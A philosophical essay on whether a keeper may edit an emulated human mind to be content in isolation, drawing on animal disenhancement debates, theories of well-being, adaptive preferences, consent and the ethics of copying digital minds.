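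Monsó and Hintze argue that even if only pleasure matters, Wilbur may lose some of it. They suggest that good experiences may feel better in contrast with bad ones, but acknowledge that psychologists disagree. Wilbur might also never experience flow, the pleasure of being absorbed in a task that is just difficult enough. They speculate that a task can be a challenge only for someone it could frustrate or worry.

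They think his relationships would suffer as well. He couldn't miss another pig, grieve for one or make up after a quarrel. He might also stop helping others. In one experiment, rats given an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped rat, though they still opened a container to get chocolate. Shriver had suggested that it could be an advantage if disenhanced cows were no longer distressed when farmers took their calves away. Monsó and Hintze reply that a mother's love may not deserve to be called love if she feels no grief at separation.

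Finally, Wilbur would have less reason to act, since boredom and discomfort often prompt animals to do things. As a pig content with everything, he would also never protest, so he couldn't tell anyone that something was wrong. Monsó and Hintze regard an animal's attempts to escape or resist as a form of political participation, because these attempts show people how it wants to be treated.

Some of this seems exaggerated. Monsó and Hintze say that Wilbur's companions would become interchangeable to him, but he could still enjoy one pig's company much more than another's and seek it out. Curiosity and the prospect of a good meal could also motivate him without any discomfort. The argument is strongest where the bad feeling is part of something good, as it may be in grief.

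A feeling edit would remove much less than Wilbur has lost. The emulation could still find a book dull, get frustrated by a hard problem or fear a fire, so most of the argument about flow and action wouldn't apply. But the edit would affect the feelings that matter most to the argument about relationships. If the emulation thought of its husband during the thirty days, it might remember him fondly without minding his absence. This might be a relief for a month, but a permanent edit would probably change the marriage.

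Removing distress also affects protest differently in a person than in an animal. Wilbur can object to his treatment only by acting on how he feels, whereas the emulation could believe that its isolation was unjust and say so without feeling lonely. But an emulation that felt no distress might never complain, and its keeper might not take a complaint seriously if it did.

The recommendation to improve the surroundings is more persuasive for emulations than for farm animals. Shriver and McConnachie doubt that farms could let all their livestock graze freely if the human population and demand for meat keep growing. A keeper needs no extra land to put two emulations in the same virtual garden. If the keeper can do this easily, there seems little reason for an engineer to spend years working out how to remove loneliness safely.

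### Integrity and dignity

Some critics think disenhancement can be bad for an animal even if the animal feels better. Bovenkerk and colleagues argued in 2001 that it can damage an animal's integrity, meaning its wholeness. Ortiz argued in 2004 that it can offend an animal's dignity by interfering with abilities that are normal for its species.

Shriver and McConnachie reply by imagining a choice between creating two animals, one that lacks a normal capacity but has a good life overall, and one that is intact but has a bad life overall. If integrity has any weight of its own, they argue, it must sometimes be right to create the intact animal, which they find unacceptable. This argument isn't quite decisive, because a defender of integrity could give it only enough weight to settle a choice between equally happy animals. But then integrity would be no objection to an alteration that made an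 animal happier.

Their other reply relies on the philosopher Peter Railton's view that nothing can be good for a person unless that person would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Railton called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". They argue that pigs have no concept of integrity and would need a completely different sort of mind to value it, so integrity can't be part of what is good for a pig.

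This reply fails for an emulated adult, who may strongly value integrity. A mother might prefer a month of loneliness to becoming, even for that month, a person who doesn't miss her children. Railton's condition then supports the objection, because she finds remaining unedited attractive. Another emulation might not care about its integrity and might welcome the relief. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what the particular emulation values, which a keeper can find out by asking before making any edit.

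The objection that such changes violate the integrity of the species is weaker, both for animals and for emulations. Species have no fixed nature, since their typical behaviour changes over time and some members always differ from the rest. Thompson also pointed out that a species doesn't itself suffer or benefit. An emulation is already a very unusual human being, as it has no biological body and may run a thousand times faster than a biological brain. If departing from what is normal for humans were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to make the emulation at all.

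Gibson, an Oxford graduate student, suggests in an essay against disenhancement that some treatment may be bad even for a being that doesn't suffer from it. She imagines Martians who feel no pain and can regrow their limbs. She argues that it would still seem abhorrent if they deliberately maimed each other, and that confinement and isolation might also be bad in themselves. But people may be reacting to the Martians' contempt for each other, and a keeper who isolates an emulation need not feel contempt for it. Her example is better evidence that it matters how people treat each other than that solitude is bad for someone who is happy with it.

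### Whether modification entrenches bad conditions

Animal campaigners often object that modifying animals helps bad farms continue. Friends of the Earth (2026) complains that companies are designing animals to survive crowding, stress and disease instead of reducing these problems. It says that heat-tolerant cattle and disease-resistant pigs make the cruelty of factory farming seem normal. Monsó and Hintze also worry that disenhancement would make intensive farming more acceptable to the public. They oppose intensive farming for environmental reasons as well.

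Shriver and McConnachie say that antibiotics reduced some diseases on farms but presumably also allowed farmers to confine animals more closely, and they accept that genetic resistance to disease could do the same. They doubt that it would, because large food companies had been promising better conditions and the public was unlikely to forget those promises. They also consider it too speculative to say that improving welfare delays larger reforms, because thinking about welfare might just as easily lead people to demand more. They think nobody should block a definite improvement because of such a guess.

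Someone can support modifying animals without defending the conditions they are kept in. Shulman (2012), in *Breeding happier livestock*, proposed using ordinary breeding to make farm animals happier, but added that this would not justify factory farming. Gibson argues that farmers would adopt disenhancement to increase their profits while attracting less criticism, and that someone who really cared about animals couldn't endorse it for that reason. A bad motive wouldn't make the animals suffer more, but it would make the farmer less likely to improve their housing later.

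The objection is more serious for emulations. Closer confinement eventually makes farm animals ill or less productive, which gives farmers some reason to limit it. A keeper whose edit removed both the loneliness and the damage would have no such reason, and could extend thirty days of isolation to thirty years. Shriver and McConnachie rely partly on pressure from shoppers, but people who paid for an emulation's work might never learn how it lived.

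In one respect, though, emulations would be easier to help later than farm animals. A farmer who wants to give hens more room may have to replace an expensive building and wait for a new flock. A keeper could restore an emulation's saved settings and introduce it to a companion on the same day. A keeper who meant the edit to be temporary could set a date for reversing it and find the companion before making the edit.

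## Whether a contented but isolated mind is still badly off

Suppose the keeper never sets a date for reversing the edit, and the emulation spends thirty years alone instead of thirty days. The feeling edit and the desire edit both work perfectly, and isolation does no other damage. The emulation reads, works and sleeps in its flat. It never feels lonely or wishes for visitors, and it remembers its old friends without missing them. Many people enjoy a month alone, so thirty days would hardly test anyone's view of welfare, but thirty years is a large part of a life.

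This section is about how well the emulation's life goes for it, which philosophers call its well-being. The life could be bad, or it could be perfectly bearable and still much worse than a life with friends. Whether the keeper wronged the emulation by editing it is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the emulation agreed to the edit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better even if they bring no pleasure and fulfil no desire.

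### Removing a harm and supplying a good

A hedonist could compare the keeper's options by scoring how pleasant each one feels, with zero for an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. These scores are invented:

| Situation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Alone, unedited | −40 |
| Alone, edited | 0 |
| In company, unedited | +30 |

The edit makes the emulation 40 points better off, while company would make it 70 points better off. The edit removes all the misery of isolation, but the emulation still misses 30 points' worth of enjoyment, just as someone who took a drug that abolished hunger would miss the pleasure of a meal.

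However, hedonists don't object to editing as such, and different scores would favour it. The edited emulation scores 0 on the assumption that it enjoys its books and work very little. If it enjoyed them enough to score +35, it would be better off alone than in company. Editing would also be better if the only available companion were so unpleasant that living with them scored −10.

Company might also be available only some of the time. Suppose the unedited emulation scores +30 while it has company and −40 whenever it is alone. If it has company for a fraction *p* of its waking hours, its average score is

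30*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 40

This is higher than the edited emulation's 0 only if *p* is more than 4/7, or about nine hours of a sixteen-hour day. But the assumption is too pessimistic, because people don't become miserable the moment a visitor leaves. In the mouse experiments, one hour together satisfied a need that had built up over five days. If a daily visit kept the emulation at +10 all day, an hour of company would be better than the edit.

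The keeper could also combine the edit with visits. After a feeling edit that left the pleasure of company intact, the emulation might score +30 during visits and 0 between them. If it had visitors for a fraction *p* of the time, its average would be 30*p*, which is higher than the 0 it would get from the edit alone. So a hedonist who approves of the edit still has a reason to want visitors.

A more ambitious keeper could add pleasure directly. If an edit made the emulation feel +100 while it stared at a wall, a hedonist would have to prefer this to any friendship. Many people reject hedonism because of cases like this. The best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users whatever experiences they like best, such as seeming to write novels or bring about world peace. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if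 they were doing them.

An emulation's conversations with another emulation are real even though they happen in a virtual world, so living there is not the same as being on Nozick's experience machine. Giving it a puppet programmed to seem like a friend would be closer to the machine, but a hedonist would not object as long as the emulation never found out. According to the encyclopedia, hedonism shouldn't be dismissed too quickly on such grounds, since a hedonist can reply that people who value real achievements usually end up happier. This reply doesn't help much here, because the keeper can set the emulation's happiness directly.

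### Satisfying a wish and deleting it

If a desire theory is right, a feeling edit would do little for the emulation, because the emulation would still want visitors every day and not get them, even though it felt calm. A desire edit would end the frustration by removing the desire for visitors.

Whether deleting an emulation's wish for company is as good as giving it a visit depends on how one counts wishes. If a fulfilled wish counts as +1, a frustrated one as −1 and a missing one as 0, a visit takes the emulation from −1 to +1, while the edit takes it only to 0. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued against this way of counting in 1998. He imagined giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then painting the tree red. Kate now has an extra fulfilled wish, but it's hard to believe that this does her any good. Fehige concluded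 that only avoiding frustrated wishes matters. If so, deleting the emulation's wish for company is just as good as fulfilling it. But his view also implies that someone with a thousand fulfilled wishes and one frustrated one would be better off never having wanted anything.

Derek Parfit raised a problem for desire theorists who do count fulfilled desires as a benefit. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for another dose every morning. The drug is free and never runs out. Taking it would add thousands of fulfilled desires to a life, yet there seems to be no reason to start. A keeper could do something similar by replacing the emulation's desire for company with an intense desire to put its books in alphabetical order each morning. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, this edit might leave the emulation better off than having friends would.

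One solution is to give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole. Someone who would rather not be an addict then has a reason to refuse the drug, and an emulation that would rather not become a recluse has a reason to refuse the edit. But a thorough edit would change this preference too, and it isn't clear that a preference still counts after the person has lost it. Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller coaster ride. If he dislikes roller coasters by then, the ride will do him no good. Wanting to go on caring about one's family seems to matter more than the child's wish, but not just because it is stronger, since the child may have wanted his ride very badly.

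Other desire theorists count only what someone would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he can't imagine either life, so he stays. He might choose differently if he knew more. The edited emulation, by contrast, remembers years of friendship, knows exactly what it is missing and still doesn't want it. It is more like John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who understands all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

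If we stipulate that a fully rational version of the emulation would have its original desires back, and would therefore want company, we assume that those desires were the right ones, which the theory was supposed to establish. According to the encyclopedia, a true desire theory also has to be about desires people actually have. If the emulation would benefit from company it doesn't want, the benefit must come from something about company itself.

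### Friendship for someone who doesn't want it

Aristotle thought that people want things because they seem good. On that view, someone who wants friends is responding to something good about friendship, and an edit that removes the wish leaves the emulation unable to respond to that good. Two emulations might get equal pleasure from their lives and get what they want equally often, while one has friends of thirty years and the other has its books. Many people would judge that the first has the better life. Objective-list theorists rely on judgements of this kind, though the encyclopedia notes that their rivals have to as well.

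Some of them also explain why friendship belongs on the list. Perfectionists say that what is good for people is whatever develops human nature. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability*, argues that humans are social by nature and that contact with others is valuable in itself, apart from its effects on health. She adds that people's choices get much of their meaning from others who help them decide, watch them try and care about the result. An emulation that finished a difficult book after ten years would have nobody to tell, and its achievement might be worth less as a result, even though it wouldn't mind.

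Anyone who appeals to human nature has to say whether an altered being still has its old nature, a question that Bernard Rollin's critics also faced about telos. The encyclopedia mentions philosophers who think that different kinds of being, such as humans and other animals, need different theories of well-being. Apart from the edit, the emulation is almost entirely the same person as before, so it would look too convenient for a keeper to claim that it is a new kind of being for which friendship isn't a good.

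Critics call objective lists elitist because they include things that people may neither want nor enjoy. One compromise is that friendship makes life better only for people who want or enjoy it. This would satisfy Peter Railton's condition that a person must be able to find their own good attractive. It would also mean that the edited emulation loses nothing, after the edit, by having no friends.

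An objective-list theorist might agree that visits would do little for the edited emulation. Friendship involves caring about the other person, but the emulation would be polite to a visitor without caring whether they came back. The loss happens when the keeper makes the edit, and only reversing the edit could repair it. A life without friendship may still include other items on the list. A scholar who lives alone and makes important discoveries may be better off overall than a sociable person who learns and achieves little.

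### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form or weaken because they have few options. Elster thinks the fox would clearly have been better off with the grapes, which conflicts with the view that well-being is getting what one wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without them.

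He also argues, more generally, that if preferences could adapt to anything, whatever one did would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance. This is an extreme case for humans, because there are limits to what they can get used to, but a keeper that could edit desires perfectly would face it all the time. It could make the emulation want a comfortable flat or an empty grey room, and then provide either. Asking what the edited emulation prefers wouldn't show which one the keeper ought to provide.

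The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he thought could be sensible. The emulation's wishes changed in neither way, because the keeper who was denying it company edited them.

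The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. He often cited a survey of people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in India were generally more deprived. Sen thought people with very little learn to expect very little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how they are doing. He proposed judging this by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

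Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes affiliation, the ability to live with others and care about them. She describes a group of women in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but didn't consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme told them about alternatives. The edited emulation lacks affiliation both because it has nobody to be with and because it no longer cares about being with anyone. Giving it the chance to meet others would fix only the first problem.

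The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worried that aid workers might dismiss any choice they disliked as adaptive, so she proposed a narrower test. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if the person developed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if they might give it up after thinking about it and experiencing better conditions. The edited emulation's preference for solitude probably meets the first two conditions. But if the edit works perfectly, neither thought nor good company will change the preference, so it fails the third. Under this test, an imperfect edit that wore off among friends would count as more of a problem than a perfect one. Khader designed the test for people shaped by their circumstances, and it doesn't transfer well to someone whose preferences an engineer can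 make permanent.

### Defences of contentment

Adapting to one's options is often reasonable. Someone who can't afford to live by the sea may come to love the hills. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The edited emulation might well endorse its love of solitude, but the edit may have changed the values it reflects with. Its endorsement would mean more if it knew how it had come to prefer solitude and still approved.

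Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues against explaining away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. Calling a preference adaptive in Sen's and Nussbaum's sense presupposes that what the person prefers is worse than the alternative, so the label can't be evidence that it is worse. Likewise, anyone who thinks the emulation's solitude is bad for it needs a reason other than that its preference is adaptive.

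Barnes also defends the view that disability is a difference and not in itself a misfortune. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu objected that this view fails to explain why causing disability is wrong, and Barnes answered them in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*. Someone can consistently hold that one way of living is no worse than another and that nobody may force a person from one into the other. So someone can be sure that the edit is wrong without concluding that the edited emulation is badly off.

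Jessica Begon argues that calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests, or only that it is a poor guide to what others owe that person. A contented emulation could therefore be right about its own welfare and still be entitled to an opportunity for company, even if it doesn't use that opportunity.

### Sisyphus and the gods

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and it rolls back down each time. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and put something in his body that makes him long to roll stones, so that he spends eternity doing what he most wants to do. Taylor also considered letting Sisyphus build a temple with the stones, but thought Sisyphus would be bored once he had finished it. He concluded that the meaning of a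 life comes from a person's own will to do what they are doing.

Like the keeper, the gods in this story control the conditions and could let Sisyphus go, but they change him instead. Hedonists and simple desire theorists would agree that he is better off than before, assuming he enjoys the work, and it's hard to deny that he is better off in some respects. But many people are troubled by the idea that he now has nothing to complain about.

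Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), replied that contentment isn't enough for a meaningful life. Perhaps the altered Sisyphus sees value in stone-rolling that isn't there, or perhaps he has become too dull to notice that it is pointless, and neither condition would be enviable. Wolf thinks meaning requires loving something worth loving and being able to do something positive about it. She suggests his life might be different if his stone-rolling kept vultures away from a nearby town.

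By this standard, an isolated emulation's life could still have meaning. Its books may be excellent, and it needn't have false beliefs about them or about solitude. If it spends thirty years on medical research that saves strangers, its work is much more like protecting the town than like rolling a stone for no purpose. If the keeper has it sort files that nobody will read, and has edited it to love sorting, its life is close to that of Taylor's Sisyphus. Wolf also treats meaning as distinct from happiness, so an emulation could have a meaningful life while missing much of what makes a life enjoyable.

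The bioethicist Carl Elliott updated the myth with "Sisyphus on Prozac". The drug might make Sisyphus happier, but he would still be pushing the same stone. Elliott was concerned about people whose unhappiness is a reasonable response to how they live. One of his examples is an accountant in an Illinois suburb who starts to wonder whether a house and a lawnmower are all there is to life. A psychiatrist could prescribe an antidepressant, but the accountant's trouble may be with his life rather than his brain chemistry.

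Misery does Sisyphus no good either, since he can't leave the hill. Elliott's point is stronger for the accountant, who could change his life if he stayed dissatisfied long enough. The emulation can't leave its flat, but its keeper can let someone in, so its loneliness would be a response to something the keeper could fix.

### Brownlee's right against social deprivation

Brownlee argues that people have a right to company. Her 2020 book *Being Sure of Each Other*, as quoted by Collins, describes social deprivation as "a persistent lack of minimally adequate access to decent human contact". In an early draft of *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, she calls the right basic because people without company lose the health and mental abilities they need to exercise their other rights. She also calls it secure because nobody can forfeit it by behaving badly.

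Much of Brownlee's evidence concerns the damage isolation does, and the edited emulation suffers none. In the draft, she also says that the right lasts as long as a person has a strong enough interest in company, and might lapse only if that interest ceased. She was writing about wrongdoers, whose interest in company she thinks may even grow. A keeper could use the remark to claim that the edit had ended the emulation's interest. But Brownlee thinks an interest in company is more than a wish for it. According to Collins, she holds that people's core social needs "exist independently of our volitions".

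One of those needs is to be useful to others. In a discussion of the book *Being Sure of Each Other* (ed. Cornelissen, 2021), Brownlee says that people need to be needed. Her example is an old person who is cared for by a different worker each week. The old person gets help but can never ask how a carer's daughter is or show themselves to be trustworthy. In *The Lonely Heart Breaks*, Brownlee (2016) calls this kind of treatment social contribution injustice. It can involve denying people the means to contribute or not taking them seriously as contributors.

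This part of the argument is harder for a keeper to answer than the part about loneliness. A research emulation may help thousands of strangers, but nobody confides in it or relies on it to turn up. Before the edit, it might have comforted its sister when she was ill, and deleting its wish to do so doesn't make her need it any less. But some of the loss is hers, and that part shouldn't count in an account of the emulation's own well-being. Only an objective-list theorist is likely to accept the remaining claim, that mattering to someone is good for a person even if they don't care about it.

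Brownlee doesn't object to all isolation. She compares nuns, monks and explorers who choose it to people who choose to fast. Collins reports Brownlee's view that willing recluses suffer no violation of their rights as long as they keep their social abilities and still prefer to be alone. Brownlee counts emotions and attitudes among these abilities, alongside skills such as conversation. An edit that removes the wish for company and the capacity to miss anyone therefore removes some of the abilities that a willing recluse is supposed to keep, which weakens any claim by a keeper that the edited emulation is a willing recluse.

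Collins doubts that abilities should come first. She argues that social abilities matter more than the ability to play tennis because relationships matter more than tennis matches. If so, a recluse with perfect social skills and no relationships still lacks what makes those skills valuable. Collins recognises that this view could seem paternalistic, since it suggests that people need relationships they may not want.

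### The natural hermit

A born hermit is the hardest case for the view that the edited emulation is badly off. He has never wanted company, although plenty was available, and he is happy alone with his books. If he has a good life, it is hard to see why an emulation edited to have exactly his psychology would not.

Laura Valentini's *What's Wrong with Being Lonely* describes a similar case. Gertraud has a good job, money and all her civil liberties. She had friends until she was 25, but at 30 she has no meaningful relationships because she wants to be left alone. Valentini finds this life unappealing but sees no injustice in it. She does see injustice in a second version, in which Gertraud would like friends but her neighbours avoid her out of prejudice against her people. If Gertraud's employer had instead edited her at 25 to want solitude, her days would be just like those of the woman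 who chose it.

None of the three theories gives an obvious reason to rate those days differently. The hermit and the emulation feel the same pleasures and fulfil the same wishes. An objective-list theorist will say that both lack friendship, and so must conclude either that the emulation is doing as well as the hermit or that the hermit is badly off too.

Some philosophers think well-being depends partly on where a person's satisfaction comes from. L. W. Sumner argued in 1996 that satisfaction with one's life counts only if it is authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. Satisfaction engineered by someone else would fail that test. But the hermit didn't choose his temperament either, since it came from his genes and upbringing.

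Suppose a stroke leaves a sociable woman with the hermit's psychology. Nobody manipulated her, yet most people would think something bad had happened to her, much as they would about the emulation. This suggests that the loss comes from the change itself, whatever caused it. The keeper's involvement matters a great deal to who is to blame, but probably not to how well the emulation's years alone go.

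The size of the loss depends on what the person could have had instead. Suppose that solitude gives the hermit, the woman and the emulation 20 units of wellbeing a year, and that the woman and the emulation would each have got 30 from life with their friends. Each of them then loses 10 units a year. They may still have better lives overall than the hermit, because they had years of friendship before the change. An edit can therefore make an emulation worse off than it would otherwise have been, even if it is no worse off than a contented hermit.

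By the same arithmetic, if an engineer could edit the hermit to get 30 a year from friendship, leaving him alone would also leave him 10 a year worse off than he could be. Yet few people would think he needed treatment. They may think he should decide how to live, which is a point about his rights more than his welfare. They may also doubt that friendship would suit him better, and his history supports that doubt, because he had the chance to make friends and went on preferring solitude. The edited emulation's preference provides no such evidence, because the edit would have produced the same preference however well friendship suited the emulation before.

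Real hermits may not be as solitary as this one. Collins notes that Henry David Thoreau and two other famous loners in Brownlee's book all had friends or companions. Coverdale (2022), in *Social connection, interdependence, and being sure of ourselves*, describes a family friend who became an enclosed Carmelite nun, and suggests that some recluses give up human company to deepen another relationship, such as one with God. Christopher Knight is a closer match. He lived alone in the woods of Maine for 27 years, until his arrest in 2013 for stealing food and supplies from nearby cabins, and told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had never been lonely. One man's account is weak evidence that thirty years without anyone can be good for a person, but it suggests that a person can be content with such a life without being edited.

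## Consent, copies and minds created to be content alone

Christopher Knight liked being alone, and nobody had made him that way. Suppose, by contrast, that a sociable woman called Ruth has had her brain scanned, and a keeper has the file. The keeper wants an emulation that will sit contentedly in its flat. Ruth's emulation might already be running and edit itself, or the keeper might edit it. The keeper could also edit the stored file before starting it, or ignore Ruth's file and copy someone like Knight. The results might look the same, but different people would have grounds for complaint:

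| What happens | Who could complain | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A running emulation edits itself | The emulation, if its keeper refused it company | Being pushed into the edit |
| The keeper edits a running emulation | The emulation | Losing the ability to miss people without agreeing to it |
| The keeper edits a stored copy, then starts it | Ruth, and probably the emulation | Misuse of her scan, and the removal of an ability the emulation would have had |
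| The keeper copies only people who tolerate solitude | Anyone copied without permission, and sociable emulations looking for work | The copying, and unfair competition |

### Peer, who edits himself

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) depicts an extreme case of self-editing. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, explains that even the richest of the novel's emulations, called Copies, run seventeen times slower than people outside, and poorer ones run slower still. Peer, a Copy of a man named David Hawthorne, is one of the poorer ones. Peer gives up contact with the outside world, so his speed no longer matters to him, and he repeatedly rewrites his own mind. Software he set up gives him a new passion at random intervals, and at one point he has carved more than 160,000 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying. By the end he is an "endless series of people", connected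 only by a little memory.

Nobody forces Peer to do this, and he enjoys the results, so it's hard to say who has wronged him. Farnell regards Peer's attempt to build a nation out of fragments of himself as a narcissistic way of filling an emotional void. That may be a good reason to think his life goes badly, but it isn't evidence that anyone mistreated him.

Peer's poverty is a better reason for doubt. He loses interest in the outside world when he can barely afford to keep up with it, which looks like an adaptive preference. An emulation would have a stronger complaint if its keeper refused it visitors and gave it an editing program, because the keeper would be pressuring it to make the edit.

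Repeated edits raise another problem, because each one changes the mind that decides on the next. Hawthorne might have agreed to an edit that let him enjoy a week alone. The person he became might have agreed to stop missing his friends, and the person after that to forget them. Each edit would have the consent of the person being edited, yet the series could end with someone Hawthorne would have hated to become.

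### The keeper's power

If the keeper makes the edit, the emulation may have no say. Chomanski explains this kind of power using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. Someone is vulnerable to another person if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from that person, who is free to withhold it. An isolated emulation is vulnerable to its keeper in this way because it needs company and only the keeper can provide it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. It falls if several independent people could meet the need, if the need is less important, or if whoever can meet it has less freedom to refuse.

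By this definition, an edit could make the emulation less vulnerable, because a keeper can't use the threat of solitude to control an emulation that doesn't need company. This would be an advantage, at least if company stops being good for someone who no longer wants it. But to make the edit, the keeper would use a much greater power over the emulation by deciding what it needs.

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether anyone should have such power. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also put an undetectable device in the child's body that only Balthasar can control. He can use it to change the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or to kill the child instantly.

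Chomanski thinks Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone could always be relied on to act justly, but should refuse it if everyone were selfish and cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing the device, and Chomanski thinks the same is true of scientists who create emulations.

The thought experiment is about accepting the device, and doesn't settle when Balthasar may use it. Suppose he is perfectly just, but finding friends for the child is a nuisance, and he could use the device to make the child happy alone. A just man who could find the child some friends would presumably do that instead.

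Chomanski notes that adults often let other people control what happens to them, as when they board a plane, and that this is acceptable partly because they choose it. Nobody can choose to be created as an emulation. He prefers to protect emulations by letting them hire competing agencies to look after their interests, and switch agencies if conditions become disagreeable. Editing an emulation to tolerate isolation could weaken this protection, because it would then have little reason to switch agencies when isolated.

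### Consent that comes from the edit

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list principles that they find plausible but don't fully endorse. One is that designing AIs to have particular motivations is "not generally wrong", though some ways of doing it may be. Another is that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. However, they don't think consent reliably protects even minds as capable as a human adult's. They worry especially about consent that someone has engineered, and about an unusually compliant individual who can be copied in huge numbers.

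Suppose the keeper edits Ruth's emulation to love solitude and then asks whether it minds being alone. It says no, but it would have said no whether or not the edit was good for it. Bostrom and Shulman add that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created. An edit that left the emulation lonely but made it say it was glad to be alone would break this rule. If the edit ended the loneliness, it would not break the rule, and the emulation's "no" would be an honest report of how it felt. But that answer still wouldn't be permission for an edit the keeper had already made.

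Rules about what a mind can say might not prevent edits to what it wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave. A display edit would violate the first requirement by preventing the emulation from expressing its interests. A desire edit might meet all three, because the emulation would still be able to ask to leave but would never want to.

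Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a case close to the proposed edit. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To check that her goals will stay aligned with human values, the company exposes her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. These experiences sometimes turn her against the goals the company has given her, so it adjusts her neural parameters until this mostly stops happening. The adjustment is meant to keep Emma safe and useful when she is excluded, but she may feel just as bad as before. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company probably wrongs her, including causing her to suffer and brainwashing her.

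They doubt that the company could solve the problem by getting Emma's consent. The company would need her agreement before it started the process that makes her agreeable. Her consent would have to be informed, but the company has to deceive her to test her. The treatment would normally harm someone and isn't mainly for her benefit, so it calls for stronger evidence of consent, as donating a kidney to a stranger does. Emma's mind also changes so much that her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

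Ruth's emulation is in a better position because it has an adult's values from the start. The keeper can ask it before changing anything and has no need to lie. But the keeper still needs strong evidence, and still has the problem of knowing whether the emulation agrees after the edit has changed it.

Steve Petersen argues that it would be permissible to make people who want above all to serve. His example, which Bradley and Saad discuss, is the Person-o-matic, an imaginary machine that makes artificial people to order. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could make Emma this way, because the company has to develop her mind gradually and shape her values as it goes. Petersen's argument fits an emulation of a particular adult even less well, because Ruth's emulation starts with all of Ruth's wishes, while a person made to order has no earlier wishes to override.

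### Copying one willing person many times

A keeper who copies a natural hermit doesn't need to engineer anyone's consent. But consent normally protects workers partly because employers need it from so many people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would happily take a job that meant years alone, and a keeper has a million such jobs to fill. A city of a million people would supply only a hundred volunteers, so the keeper would have to offer everyone else company or much better pay. If the keeper can copy people, one volunteer is enough to fill every job, and it no longer matters that almost everyone else would refuse.

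The economist Robin Hanson predicts strong selection of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). Oesterheld writes in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that Hanson expects employers to copy emulations for particular jobs, until copies of about a thousand outstanding people dominate the economy. Competition would favour those who think a life with little leisure is worth living and don't mind making copies that exist only briefly. They would also be less likely to resent having been created, since an earlier copy of themselves would have decided to create them.

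Hanson expects employers to favour the traits of productive people, who tend to be married and extroverted, and he expects many emulations to work in teams, so the most copied people may not be hermits. Employers might seek hermits only for solitary jobs. Oesterheld expects stricter regulation than Hanson does, and warns that guesses about the values of emulations should change anyone's probabilities by a few percentage points at most.

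A hermit who agreed to be copied and enjoys the work may have nothing to complain about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering a ban on simulating any living person without their consent, which would protect people whose temperament made them valuable to copy. Sociable emulations would have a different complaint, because employers would have little reason to provide company when thousands of copies that never ask for it are competing for the same work.

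The hermit might also be wrong about what he can tolerate. Knight could have left the woods at any time in his 27 years there, which may have made it easier to stay. If a copy of someone like him asked for company after ten years, the keeper could delete it and start again from the original file. In Bradley and Saad's example, a company repeatedly returns Emma to earlier states in which she works well. For office work, it prefers her to believe she has just had a nap and returned from a nice holiday. A keeper could do the same with the hermit, so that every new copy sincerely agreed to the job and none lasted long enough to regret it. The copies with the strongest complaint could not make it because they would have been deleted.

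### The non-identity problem

The hermit's copy can't easily complain that the keeper should have copied someone sociable and given them friends, because then it would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem. In a standard example, a woman with a short illness will probably have a child with a serious disability if she conceives now, and a healthy child if she waits three months. She doesn't wait, and she has a disabled child whose life is worth living. Most people think she should have waited. But a child conceived later would have come from a different egg and sperm and been someone else, so it is hard to say whom she harmed.

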